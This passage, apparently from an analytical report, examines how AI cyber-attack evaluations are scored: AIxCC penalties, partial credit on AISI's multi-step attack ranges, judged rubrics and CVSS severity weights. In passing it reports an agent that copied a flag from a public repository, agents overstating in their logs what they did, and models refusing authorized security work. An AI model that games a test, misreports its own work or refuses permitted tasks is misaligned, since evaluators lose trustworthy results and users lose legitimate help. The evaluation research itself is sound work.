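The rules also create different incentives to submit doubtful reports. Suppose E, with its 20 valid and 20 invalid findings, is considering one more. Under the AIxCC multiplier, the report adds 1.06 points if it is valid and subtracts 0.13 if it is invalid, so E should submit it if it has more than about an 11% chance of being valid. Under the linear multiplier, the gain is 0.76 and the loss is 0.24, so the threshold is about 24%. With a fixed deduction of 0.5 points, the threshold is always one in three.

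A precision floor can make a score drop abruptly. With a floor of 60%, an agent with 20 valid and 13 invalid findings keeps all its points, but it loses them all with one more invalid finding. An agent well above the floor can add guesses without penalty. Multipliers depend only on proportions, so an agent with 4 valid findings and 1 invalid one gets the same multiplier as an agent with 200 and 50, even though someone has to deal with 50 false reports from the second. With a fixed deduction for each invalid finding, the total penalty rises with the number of false reports, so it follows the reader's workload more closely.

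All of these penalties increase the effect of validity-check errors on the score. Under a rule that ignores invalid findings, agent H in the earlier example loses five points when the list wrongly marks five of its findings as false. If the rule also deducts one point for each invalid finding, H loses ten. An evaluator with an incomplete list should therefore keep penalties light until experts have reviewed the unmatched reports.

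### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored its finalists

AIxCC ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final, where their systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java programs without human help. The final's scoring guide (AIxCC, 2025) gives 2 points for an input that reproducibly crashes the program and 6 for a working patch. Teams also received alerts like those from code-scanning tools, and earned 1 point for judging correctly whether an alert was real. They could earn up to 7 more by linking the crash, patch and alert that belonged to the same vulnerability, but lost points for wrong links.

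The organizers also rewarded speed by multiplying the points for crashes, patches and alert judgments by 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time), which falls from 1 at the start of a challenge to 0.5 at the deadline. A patch submitted halfway through earned 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. They then added up the points for the challenge and applied the accuracy multiplier to the total.

| Accurate share r | Multiplier 1 − (1 − r)⁴ | Points lost |
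|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.938 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.870 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.590 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 96% |

The cuts at r = 0.5 and r = 0.4 match the 6% and 13% that Zhang and colleagues give. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by the team that finished fourth, shows the formula with a division by 4 in place of the fourth power. This is almost certainly a typesetting error, because it would mean a cut of 12.5% at r = 0.5 instead of 6%.

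The organizers wanted to reward accuracy and discourage brute force. The curve discourages brute force well, since a system that is right once in a hundred tries loses 96% of its points. It gives systems that are already fairly accurate much less incentive to improve, because going from 70% to 90% accuracy raises a score by less than 1%.

The organizers did not count repeated crashes from the same bug as inaccurate. They also did not count patches that compiled but failed the program's tests, because real developers also revise patches after a failed test. They did count duplicate patches and patches that failed to stop the crash. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls that the different treatment of duplicate crashes and duplicate patches caused "a whole lot of headaches". Shortly before the deadline, the team added a component that tested each patch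 against the crashes from other bugs. If two patches each stopped the other's crash, the system submitted only one. The fourth-placed team capped its submissions at five patches per vulnerability. AIxCC therefore partly measured how well each team had adapted to the scoring rule.

Zhang and colleagues publish the final scores and the deductions for inaccuracy. Adding a team's deduction to its final score gives its score before the deduction. Multiplying its patch count by its accuracy gives its number of good patches.

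| Team | Before deduction | Deduction | Final score | Good patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 | 20 of 63 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 136.0 | 0.1 | 135.9 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.3 | 0.3 | 105.0 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 10.7 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 1 of 3 |

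The deduction moved Theori from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits, and changed no other places. Without it, Theori would have finished seven points ahead of Trail of Bits. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025), second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million, so the deduction cost Theori $1.5 million and gained Trail of Bits the same amount.

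Scaling all the deductions by the same factor shows how sensitive the ranking is to their size. Theori would finish second, ahead of Trail of Bits, if the deductions were less than about 45% of their actual size (at 45%, both teams score roughly 219.7; for Theori, this is 227.0 − 0.45 × 16.3). Shellphish would overtake Fuzzing Brain for fourth if the deductions were more than about 2.3 times their actual size. Between these values the ranking doesn't change, and Team Atlanta wins at any plausible setting. This scaling can't show what the linear multiplier would have done, because the organizers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately. Most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's invalid submissions came in bursts on a few challenges, so they could reduce only the points earned on those challenges.

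A maintainer might have ranked the teams differently. Theori and Trail of Bits produced almost the same number of good patches, 20 and 19, but Theori also submitted 43 bad ones and Trail of Bits only 5. Including crash inputs, Theori made 64 invalid submissions and lost an average of roughly a quarter of a point for each, while a good patch earned between 3 and 6 points. Fuzzing Brain earned 68.8 points for its 14 good patches after the deduction, compared with 54.3 for Shellphish's 11. Deducting a further 0.32 points for each of Fuzzing Brain's 46 bad patches would have erased that lead.

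Accuracy explains little of the winner's lead over the other teams. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of it to whether the systems kept running for all 143 hours. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped gaining points partway through, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space to build. The standings are a fair result of the contest but poor evidence of which team's methods find the most bugs.

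### Who bears the cost

The argument for heavy penalties is that false reports take time that maintainers could spend on real ones. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, so they have little time to spare. Agents make this worse because they produce reports cheaply. DARPA puts the average cost of an AIxCC task at about $152, so an operator can send far more reports than a small project can review. The operator has little reason to send fewer unless the score or payment accounts for the time maintainers spend reviewing them.

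Suppose a valid finding saves the maintainers b hours and reading any report takes t hours. E's 40 reports then save a net 20b − 40t hours, and F's 15 reports save 15b − 15t. E is more useful as long as t is less than a fifth of b. If a valid finding saves ten hours, E is more useful when a report takes one hour to read, but less useful when it takes three. An evaluator who knows roughly how long triage takes can use that time to set the penalty instead of picking a round number.

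Reading time depends on what comes with the report. If the agent supplies inputs meant to crash the program, the maintainer's computer can try them overnight and discard those that don't work, so t is close to zero. This may be why Mozilla was willing to take Anthropic's reports in bulk without prior validation. Someone has to read each patch carefully, however, because more than a third of Claude Code's patches passed all the automatic tests and were still wrong. AIxCC counted a bad crash input and a bad patch equally in the accurate share, although the patch wastes much more time. A better rule for maintainers would give a small penalty for inputs that software can reject and one several times larger for bad patches.

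The case for light penalties is strong when an evaluation is meant to decide whether a model is dangerous. An attacker who tries 40 exploits and finds that 20 work has 20 ways in, and the failures only used some computing time. Multiplying the model's score by 0.5 for those failures understates the danger. A low precision score is not reassuring if the agent can test its own ideas.

This argument weakens when failures have consequences. On a monitored network, a single failed exploit may alert the defenders and end the attack. Some ideas are also risky to test, for example when a failed attempt can crash the target. A penalty based on the share of invalid reports is still the wrong tool, because what matters is whether the defenders noticed. Running the test on a defended network and recording which attacks succeed before anyone detects them is more informative.

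Evaluators should therefore count only valid findings, with no deduction for invalid ones, when they assess the danger from attackers who can test exploits freely. When they advise maintainers or companies that must read the reports, they should deduct a fixed amount for each invalid finding, based on triage time. If one evaluation serves both audiences, publishing the numbers of valid and invalid findings separately lets each audience apply its own deduction. The AIxCC multiplier doesn't suit either purpose especially well, though it was a sensible choice for a contest whose organizers wanted teams to take risks without submitting a flood of guesses.

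### Answers that cannot be scored

Some outputs are neither valid nor invalid, because the scoring software can't extract an answer from them. Leaving these out of the denominator can produce absurd scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case, from a September 2026 audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. These benchmarks are knowledge tests, so models answer questions rather than carry out attacks.

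In one task of the benchmark CTI-Bench, a model must name the type of weakness behind each vulnerability. The software could read only two of the 1,000 responses from Google's Gemma-4, and both were correct. The benchmark's rule divides correct answers by readable answers, which gives 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Two correct answers out of two would be weak evidence even if they were a random sample, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%. The 0.2% is also a bad estimate of the model's ability, because Gemma-4 scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standardized prompts, settings and answer extraction.

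A second benchmark, AthenaBench, has the same problem on a wider scale. In one of its tasks, models rate vulnerabilities under CVSS, the standard system for scoring severity from 0 to 10. The original software drops any rating it can't read, which affected nine of the ten models tested. Berriche and colleagues rescored the same outputs, treating each unreadable rating as the largest possible error. Scores fell by up to 85.4 percentage points, with a median drop of 55.9 among those nine. Treating a formatting mistake as the worst possible answer is harsh, so the new scores are better read as a lower bound. But a gap that large means the original scores depended mostly on which answers the software could read.

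The same choice arises in hacking evaluations when an agent refuses a task, runs out of money or loses its connection. Milner and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if it went over a $3 budget, and they excluded 47 runs that they could not evaluate. The exclusion made little difference, because the agents recovered 1,056 flags in the 1,388 remaining runs (76.1%), and counting all 47 as failures would lower the figure to 73.6%. In any evaluation, researchers can test whether missing runs affect the conclusion by counting them first as failures and then as successes.

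If it does change, the cause of each missing result should decide how it counts. A run that ended because the agent hit its time or cost limit is a failure under the test conditions, but the evaluator should repeat a run that ended because the evaluator's server broke, since it gives no evidence about the agent. AIxCC similarly left its own server errors out of the accuracy calculation. The agent that copied its flag from a public repository could not reach its target, so that run should also have been repeated, but it was counted as a success.

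Refusals are harder to classify. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 40. It solves 30% of all tasks and 75% of those it attempts. The 30% figure reflects what an ordinary user can get from the model. The 75% figure is closer to what someone could get after bypassing its safeguards, but only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others. They may well be harder, because a model may refuse the most ambitious attacks. Evaluators can measure performance without safeguards directly by repeating the test with them off, as AISI did on its Zero Energy range.

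## Giving credit for partial progress

Many attempts at a difficult attack stop partway. An agent might map a network, steal a password, break into two machines and get stuck on the third. The evaluator then has to decide how much credit to give for the unfinished work. One run in an AISI study gets 69%, 43% or 0% depending on the scoring rule.

### Four ways to score an unfinished attack

All-or-nothing scoring gives full credit for reaching the goal and none for anything less, on the assumption that the steps along the way have no value of their own. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, considers flags too binary to measure progress. Ghanem suggests analyzing the logs as well, using checkpoints set in advance or automatic graders that find where agents get stuck.

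Under equal credit per step, an agent earns 1/32 of the marks for each step of a 32-step attack. This assumes that all steps matter equally, and it makes the score depend on how the designer divides the attack into steps. A designer who splits "search the network" into five steps multiplies the reward for searching by five relative to the other steps.

An evaluator can also weight the steps, so that the score is the total weight of the completed steps divided by the total weight of all steps. A common weight is the time a human expert would need. This assumes that steps that take experts longer are also more difficult or important for an agent, which is only partly true. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

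Difficulty ratings are an alternative to time. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system in which the designers of a test rate each step, usually from 0 to 10, before any AI attempts it. One more point means a roughly exponential increase in difficulty for a human. For a scenario with n steps rated s₁ to sₙ, the combined rating is

ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)),

plus one fifth of a separate rating for planning. The hardest step dominates this formula. With nine steps rated 1 and one rated 8, it gives 8.0 before planning, while the simple average is 1.7. The average would make a very hard attack look trivial because it also contains a lot of easy work.

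Irregular uses these ratings to describe scenarios, not to award partial credit, but they show how much a weighting scheme can matter. In its worked example, based on the Russian hacking group APT29, moving to a second machine is rated 3.4 and collecting data there is rated 0.8. The first step is worth about 4 times as much as the second if credit is proportional to the rating, and about 13 times as much if credit follows the exponential in the formula.

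The last option is a judged rubric, in which a person or a language model grades the log against a list of criteria. These may include the quality of the work as well as the steps completed. This method assumes that the grader can recognize progress and that the criteria are related to the ability to attack.

### Why a chain of steps breaks the average

In a chain, the agent can't attempt a step until it has completed the ones before it. Suppose every step of a 32-step attack has the same chance p of success once the agent reaches it. The agent then completes the whole attack with probability p³² and completes p + p² + … + p³² steps on average.

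| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 (27%) | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 (48%) | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 (73%) | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 (85%) | 72% |

None of the three columns can replace another. An agent that succeeds at 95% of the steps it tries gets through less than half of the attack on average and finishes about one time in five. Small differences in success on single steps can become large differences in outcome. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of its single tasks in network attack simulation and GPT-5.6 Sol on 94%. Astra also solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which Sol never solved. The two tests differ, so the success rates on one don't explain the results on the other, but a gap of this size on single tasks would matter, because an agent that succeeds at 94% of steps would finish only 14% of 32-step attacks.

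A chain also leaves the steps after a failure untested. An agent that gets stuck on step 5 of 32 earns nothing for the later steps, even those it could have done easily, so a low score doesn't mean that it lacks the skills for them. Ten runs of a 32-step attack are closer to ten data points than to 320, because one early obstacle can decide the result of most steps.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

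AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

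No model finished either range. The best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of 32 steps, which AISI equates to about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. That run scores 69% by steps, 43% by time (6/14) and 0% by completion. The score by time is lower than the score by steps because the remaining ten steps would take an expert an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed steps.

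AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, raises the human estimate for the same attack from 14 hours to 20 without explaining the increase. If all six extra hours belong to the steps that the best run missed, its score by time falls to 30% (6/20). If they all belong to the steps it completed, the score rises to 60% (12/20). Dividing the 6 hours from the first study by the 20 hours from the April report therefore assumes that none of the extra time belongs to the completed steps. The May update gives human times only for a separate suite of shorter tasks, not for the ranges. Experts were timed on just over a third of those tasks, and the remaining times are estimates.

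In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The earlier study also reported 22 steps, but for its best single run. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the seven incomplete runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

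| Rule | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average steps | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Average expert time | about 4.4 of 14 hours | about 7.6 of 14 hours |

The last row is a rough estimate that applies the first study's 16 minutes per step to all the unfinished runs. Mythos Preview wins under every rule, but the size of its lead depends on the rule. It does about 1.4 times as well as Opus 4.6 by steps and 1.7 times as well by time. By completion, Mythos Preview can finish a run, which Opus 4.6 was never seen to do.

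By May, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. This is weak evidence that the new version was better than GPT-5.5, since two equally good models would show a gap at least this large over a third of the time (p = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test). Even the earlier result, with 3 completions for Mythos Preview and none for Opus 4.6, is not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.21). Ten runs scored as pass or fail provide little information, so it makes sense to look at the steps as well.

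In other cases, changing the weights given to steps can reverse the ranking. If agents can do the steps only in order, no set of positive weights can reverse the ranking of two single runs, because the run that got further did everything the other did and more. But different weights can reverse a ranking based on averages over several runs. Suppose agent S reaches step 20 in every run, while agent T finishes half of its runs and stops at step 4 in the rest. S averages 20 steps and T averages 18. Measured by expert time, using the first study's figures, T leads with an average of about 7.5 hours to S's 5.5. T also completes half of its attacks, while S completes none. An evaluator who reports the average number of steps should therefore also show how far each run got.

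Cooling Tower shows how a failed attempt can leave some steps untested. Mythos Preview failed the range in April, but AISI explains that it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the result was not clear evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs a month later. Without the step-by-step record of where the model had stopped, the April total would have been misleading.

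### Subtasks with the answers revealed

Evaluators can test an agent fairly on every step by helping it past each obstacle. Cybench, a public collection of 40 CTF challenges, has a mode that divides them into 171 subtasks. The agent answers one subtask's question, the software reveals the correct answer, and the agent moves on to the next. The score no longer measures whether the agent can complete an attack on its own, because an agent that fails the hardest step receives the solution and continues.

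Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, uses this mode to evaluate security models made by his own company, Alias Robotics. The company previously counted whole challenges, but the strongest models now solve more than 80% of its set of 33 (28 for its own alias3 and 27 for GPT-5.5), which leaves little room to tell good models apart. With subtasks, the company's largest model, alias3-max, has the best score, at 56.1%.

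The company changed several other things at the same time. The old test allowed three attempts per challenge, with up to 300 interactions each, while the new one allows a single attempt of at most five steps per subtask. Mayoral-Vilches says that the two protocols are not comparable. His data suggest that scoring by subtask is not the main reason for the lower scores. Under the new limits, alias3-max completed only 13 of the 40 challenges in full, or 33%, so a count of whole challenges would no longer be near the maximum either. Subtasks are more useful for evaluating small models, which rarely complete a challenge. A small open model completed 13 of 171 subtasks, and the company's specialized version of it completed 36, a clear improvement.

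Two of the larger models were tested with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. The results were also counted both ways.

| Model | Correct subtasks | Full challenges |
|---|---|---|
| alias3-max, thinking off | 96 of 171 | 13 of 40 |
| alias3-max, thinking on | 97 of 171 | 17 of 40 |
| Mistral Large 4, on or off | 93 of 171 | 14 of 40 |

With thinking off, alias3-max beats Mistral Large 4 by three subtasks but loses by one full challenge. Neither lead means much, since each model had only one run per setting. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that thinking makes no significant difference, and turning it on did add only one subtask for alias3-max, but it also added four full challenges. With thinking on, the model apparently solved more challenges completely but made more mistakes in the others. It would take repeated runs to tell whether this effect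 is real, but it could not have been seen from the subtask total alone.

Subtasks also create new ways for scoring software to make mistakes. Kolibri-1 got credit for 4 subtasks under Cybench's original rule for finding the answer in a model's output, and for 9 under another rule applied to the same transcripts. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 29.2% covers only 38 of the 40 challenge environments, and refusals may have lowered it, since according to the paper, frontier models often decline authorized security work.

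### Checkpoints and rubrics judged from logs

Subtasks need questions with fixed answers. To score an agent that works freely, someone has to read the log and decide what the agent achieved. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark that scores logs against checkpoints taken from published solutions. A checkpoint might be recovering a password or getting an initial shell (the ability to run commands on the target). The agent can use any tool to pass a checkpoint, and all checkpoints count equally.

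Ten models attempted each of DeepRed's ten challenges three times. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag on any challenge, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given all of those agents zero. With partial credit for checkpoints, GPT-5.1 Codex Max came first with 35%, and its reported range of 29% to 44% lies above that of every other model. The next four models scored between 20% and 22%, with ranges that overlap heavily. The checkpoint scores therefore distinguish the best model in this group but don't reliably rank second to fifth place.

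Partial-credit scores depend on the judge grading the agent's logs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues first had two people grade each of 60 logs. The graders agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then automated the grading with two language models. One summarizes the log, and the other reads the summary and decides which checkpoints the agent passed.

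Agreement with the human graders depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, agreement was 0.72 with Gemini 3 Flash's summaries, 0.38 with GPT 4.1 Nano's and −0.26 with Grok 4.1 Fast's. Every judge did worse than chance with Grok's summaries, probably because they left out or distorted the evidence. The best pair comes close to the human graders, but its 0.72 is probably slightly optimistic because the researchers picked it as the best of 12 combinations on the same logs they used to measure agreement. The summaries also include the agent's own reflections, which could help an overconfident agent earn credit for things it mistakenly reports having done.

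A published solution may describe only one way in, so an agent that finds another will miss checkpoints while making real progress. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such cases when they graded logs by hand, but their challenges were fairly easy and each had a single solution path. The problem should be worse on realistic networks and with more inventive agents.

A rubric that grades quality is harder to check. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) introduced CTFJudge, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares an agent's work with an expert's solution and grades the agent on six factors: understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of reconnaissance, exploitation method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The final index is a weighted average of the six grades, with equal weights.

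This index ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro above Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Flash solved 32 of the 50 challenges and Pro solved 24. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that Pro reasons in a more structured and humanlike way. That may be true, and it could interest someone who wants to improve an agent. But the result counts against using the index to judge which model is the better attacker, because Flash got into more systems, and a break-in is no less harmful to the system's owner when the attacker's methods are untidy.

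The grades are also less well tested than DeepRed's. The main text reports no comparison with human graders, so readers can't tell from it whether the judge measures good reasoning or similarity to the expert's solution. Scores on two of the six factors, reconnaissance and understanding of the vulnerability, barely differed between successful and failed attempts, yet these factors make up a third of the index.

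### Early warning or inflated scores

The best argument for partial credit is that it shows progress before anything dangerous happens. A chart of complete attacks on The Last Ones would have stayed at zero for every model released from August 2024 to February 2026, then jumped to 3 in 10 in April and 6 in 10 in May. The average number of steps completed rose throughout that period. Governments and companies that wait for the first complete attack have little time to prepare, because most of the improvement in single steps happens while complete attacks are still rare, as the table of success rates per step shows.

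Partial credit also gives evaluators more information per run, which matters when runs are expensive, and it can show which skill an agent lacks. In DeepRed, agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of 60 steps and then tended to get lost. Some got into the target as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without trying to gain the administrator rights they needed.

The objection to partial credit is that early steps are often routine. Free tools scan networks and list web pages, and an agent that runs them has not shown that it can break into anything. Many of DeepRed's agents earned their points through this kind of reconnaissance and then failed at the later stages. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. *AgentCyberRange* found in June 2026 that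 agents completed a fair share of its tasks but were still far from reliably carrying out an attack from start to finish. A reader who sees that an agent completed "50% of the attack" may therefore assume that it did half the damage when it did none.

If the range and the budget stay the same, a rising step count is good evidence that models are getting closer to a complete attack, even if most of the steps are harmless, but it is poor evidence that a model can already do harm. Step counts also can't distinguish between models that complete every step. On Zero Energy, both Astra models get 100% under every rule that counts steps or completions, so only a harder range or another measure, such as cost or stealth, can separate them.

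### What an unfinished attack is worth to the attacker

For claims about present danger, asking whether a step would be of any use to an attacker who got no further helps to decide whether it deserves credit.

| Step | Worth something by itself? |
|---|---|
| Listing the machines on a network | Hardly, since free tools do it |
| Identifying a flaw without a working exploit | Sometimes, if it is new and someone else can exploit it |
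| Stealing a working password | Yes, the attacker can use or sell it |
| Taking control of one machine | Yes, even if the rest of the network holds |
| Installing a way to return later | Only if the attacker comes back |
| Copying a customer database | Yes, this may be the whole purpose |

Real attackers benefit from unfinished operations. In the APT29 scenario, the intruders take whatever data they can reach, send it out immediately, and then decide whether the victim is worth more effort. An all-or-nothing score based on the final step would give an agent no credit for that theft, even though the victim has already lost the data.

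The choice of which steps earn credit can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent attacks ten separate companies, and each attack has three reconnaissance steps, followed by stealing a password and then copying a database. Agent U completes only the reconnaissance at all ten companies. Agent V completes all five steps at four companies and none at the other six. If every step earns one point, U leads 30 to 20. If only the last two steps earn points, V leads 8 to 0. The second result is the better guide to danger because V copied databases from four companies, while U didn't copy any.

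How much credit to give is still debatable in some cases. The value of a stolen password depends on what it opens, and an intrusion that alerts the defenders may deserve less credit than one that completes the same steps undetected. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so their step counts don't account for detection. The ARTEMIS study had to decide how to score vulnerabilities that testers reported but had not exploited.

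The test also assumes that the agent works alone. If a human attacker can take over when the agent gets stuck, even routine reconnaissance has some value because it saves the human time. Expert hours are the natural unit for measuring that saving. By the first study's estimate, the best run on The Last Ones would have left a skilled intruder with 8 hours of work instead of 14, even though the agent never took over the network.

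## Weighting findings by severity

The small banking site in the earlier matching example had an SQL injection in its login form and a missing access check on bank statements. Each counts as one finding, though an intruder can usually do far more with the first. Evaluators who want the score to reflect this difference give each finding a severity weight. Many take the weight from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), using either its score from 0 to 10 or its labels (low, medium, high and critical). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the standard.

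### From eight ratings to one number

In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a rater describes a vulnerability by choosing a value for each of eight metrics. Four concern how easy the attack is, and three concern the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the number assigned to each value.

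| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope stays the same, FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* calculates the base score as follows:

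damage = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

impact = 6.42 × damage

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, the impact becomes 7.52 × (damage − 0.029) − 3.25 × (damage − 0.02)¹⁵, the values for low and high required privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5, and the sum of impact and exploitability is multiplied by 1.08 before capping and rounding.

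Suppose any customer who logs in to the banking site can read every other customer's statements but can't change anything. The attack works over the network, is simple, needs an ordinary account and requires no action from another user. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. Their sum is 6.43, which is rounded up to one decimal place to give 6.5. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical, so this flaw is medium. The SQL injection scores 9.8, which is critical, if it needs no account and gives the attacker full control of the system.

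A rater could reasonably describe the bank-statement flaw differently, and each change below starts from the 6.5 rating.

| The rater's reasoning | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The statements contain only limited information | 4.3 | Medium |
| Anyone can open an account, so the attack needs no privileges | 7.5 | High |
| The statements belong to a separate system, so the scope changes | 7.7 | High |

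CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, removes the scope metric. Raters instead judge the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists three values for user interaction: none, passive and active. Version 4.0 also splits attack complexity in two and replaces the formula with a lookup table based on experts' comparisons of types of vulnerability. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) introduces names that show what information a score uses. For example, CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, and CVSS-BTE adds information about current threats and the user's environment.

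### A sound order, but no unit

*Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argued that the version 3 formula had no empirical or theoretical justification and that it did arithmetic on ordered categories. "Network" is ranked worse than "local", but the ranking does not show by how much. CVSS nevertheless assigns them values of 0.85 and 0.55 and treats these numbers as measurements that can be multiplied. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, Manion, a co-author of the paper, compares this to calculating "fastest + fastest". He also belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, and recalls that even the group kept poor records of how it had arrived at the formula.

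Mell and colleagues agree that the specification does not explain its constants or why it raises a term to the 15th power. The maintainers had labeled a set of real vulnerabilities by severity and hired mathematicians to find a formula that reproduced the labels. Their formula didn't fit every vulnerability, and the least accurate score fell 0.5 points outside its intended range.

The 2022 study was partly a reply to the criticism. Its authors include several of the maintainers, as well as Spring. Twelve experts from the maintainers' group compared pairs of vulnerability types and said which was worse and whether it was much worse. The 66 types covered 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The researchers combined the answers by voting, then looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that was consistent with all the combined judgments. CVSS scores differed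 from that set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

This is good evidence that the formula expresses its maintainers' opinions, so it is reasonable to sort vulnerabilities by score. It doesn't show that those opinions predict harm. It also doesn't justify adding scores, because the experts only compared one vulnerability with another, never one with a pair of others. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), a mailing-list discussion of the Carnegie Mellon paper, the security consultant Wim Remes calls the numbers fine for ranking but "horrible to perform math on".

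### How much raters disagree

Even a perfect formula gives different scores if raters describe the same vulnerability differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each rate four of eight vulnerabilities. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, where 1 means complete agreement and values near 0 mean almost none.

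| Disputed rating | Split between the two main answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector of a flaw in Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack vector of a flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| User interaction in reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required, 24% none | 0.25 |
| User interaction in stored cross-site scripting | 58% required, 42% none | 0.02 |
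| Scope, for five vulnerabilities | about 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. Raters disagree on whether opening the page counts as user interaction. Under the official examples, it does, but about 30% of the participants had never read any of the documentation. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy.

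Some of these disagreements affect the score more than others. If the Chrome flaw gives an attacker full control, it scores 8.8 with a network attack vector and 7.8 with a local one, which is high either way. Stored cross-site scripting that needs no account and does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity can score four different numbers:

| | Interaction required | No interaction |
|---|---|---|
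| Scope unchanged | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Scope changed | 6.1 | 7.2 |

Only the last score is labeled high, so an evaluator who awards points by severity label can ignore most of this disagreement, but any disagreement that changes the label still counts in full.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their vulnerabilities again, and 68% of these participants changed at least one severity label. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) produced a different label, 27 higher and 24 lower. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately chosen metrics that experts found difficult, so a typical list of findings would probably show less disagreement.

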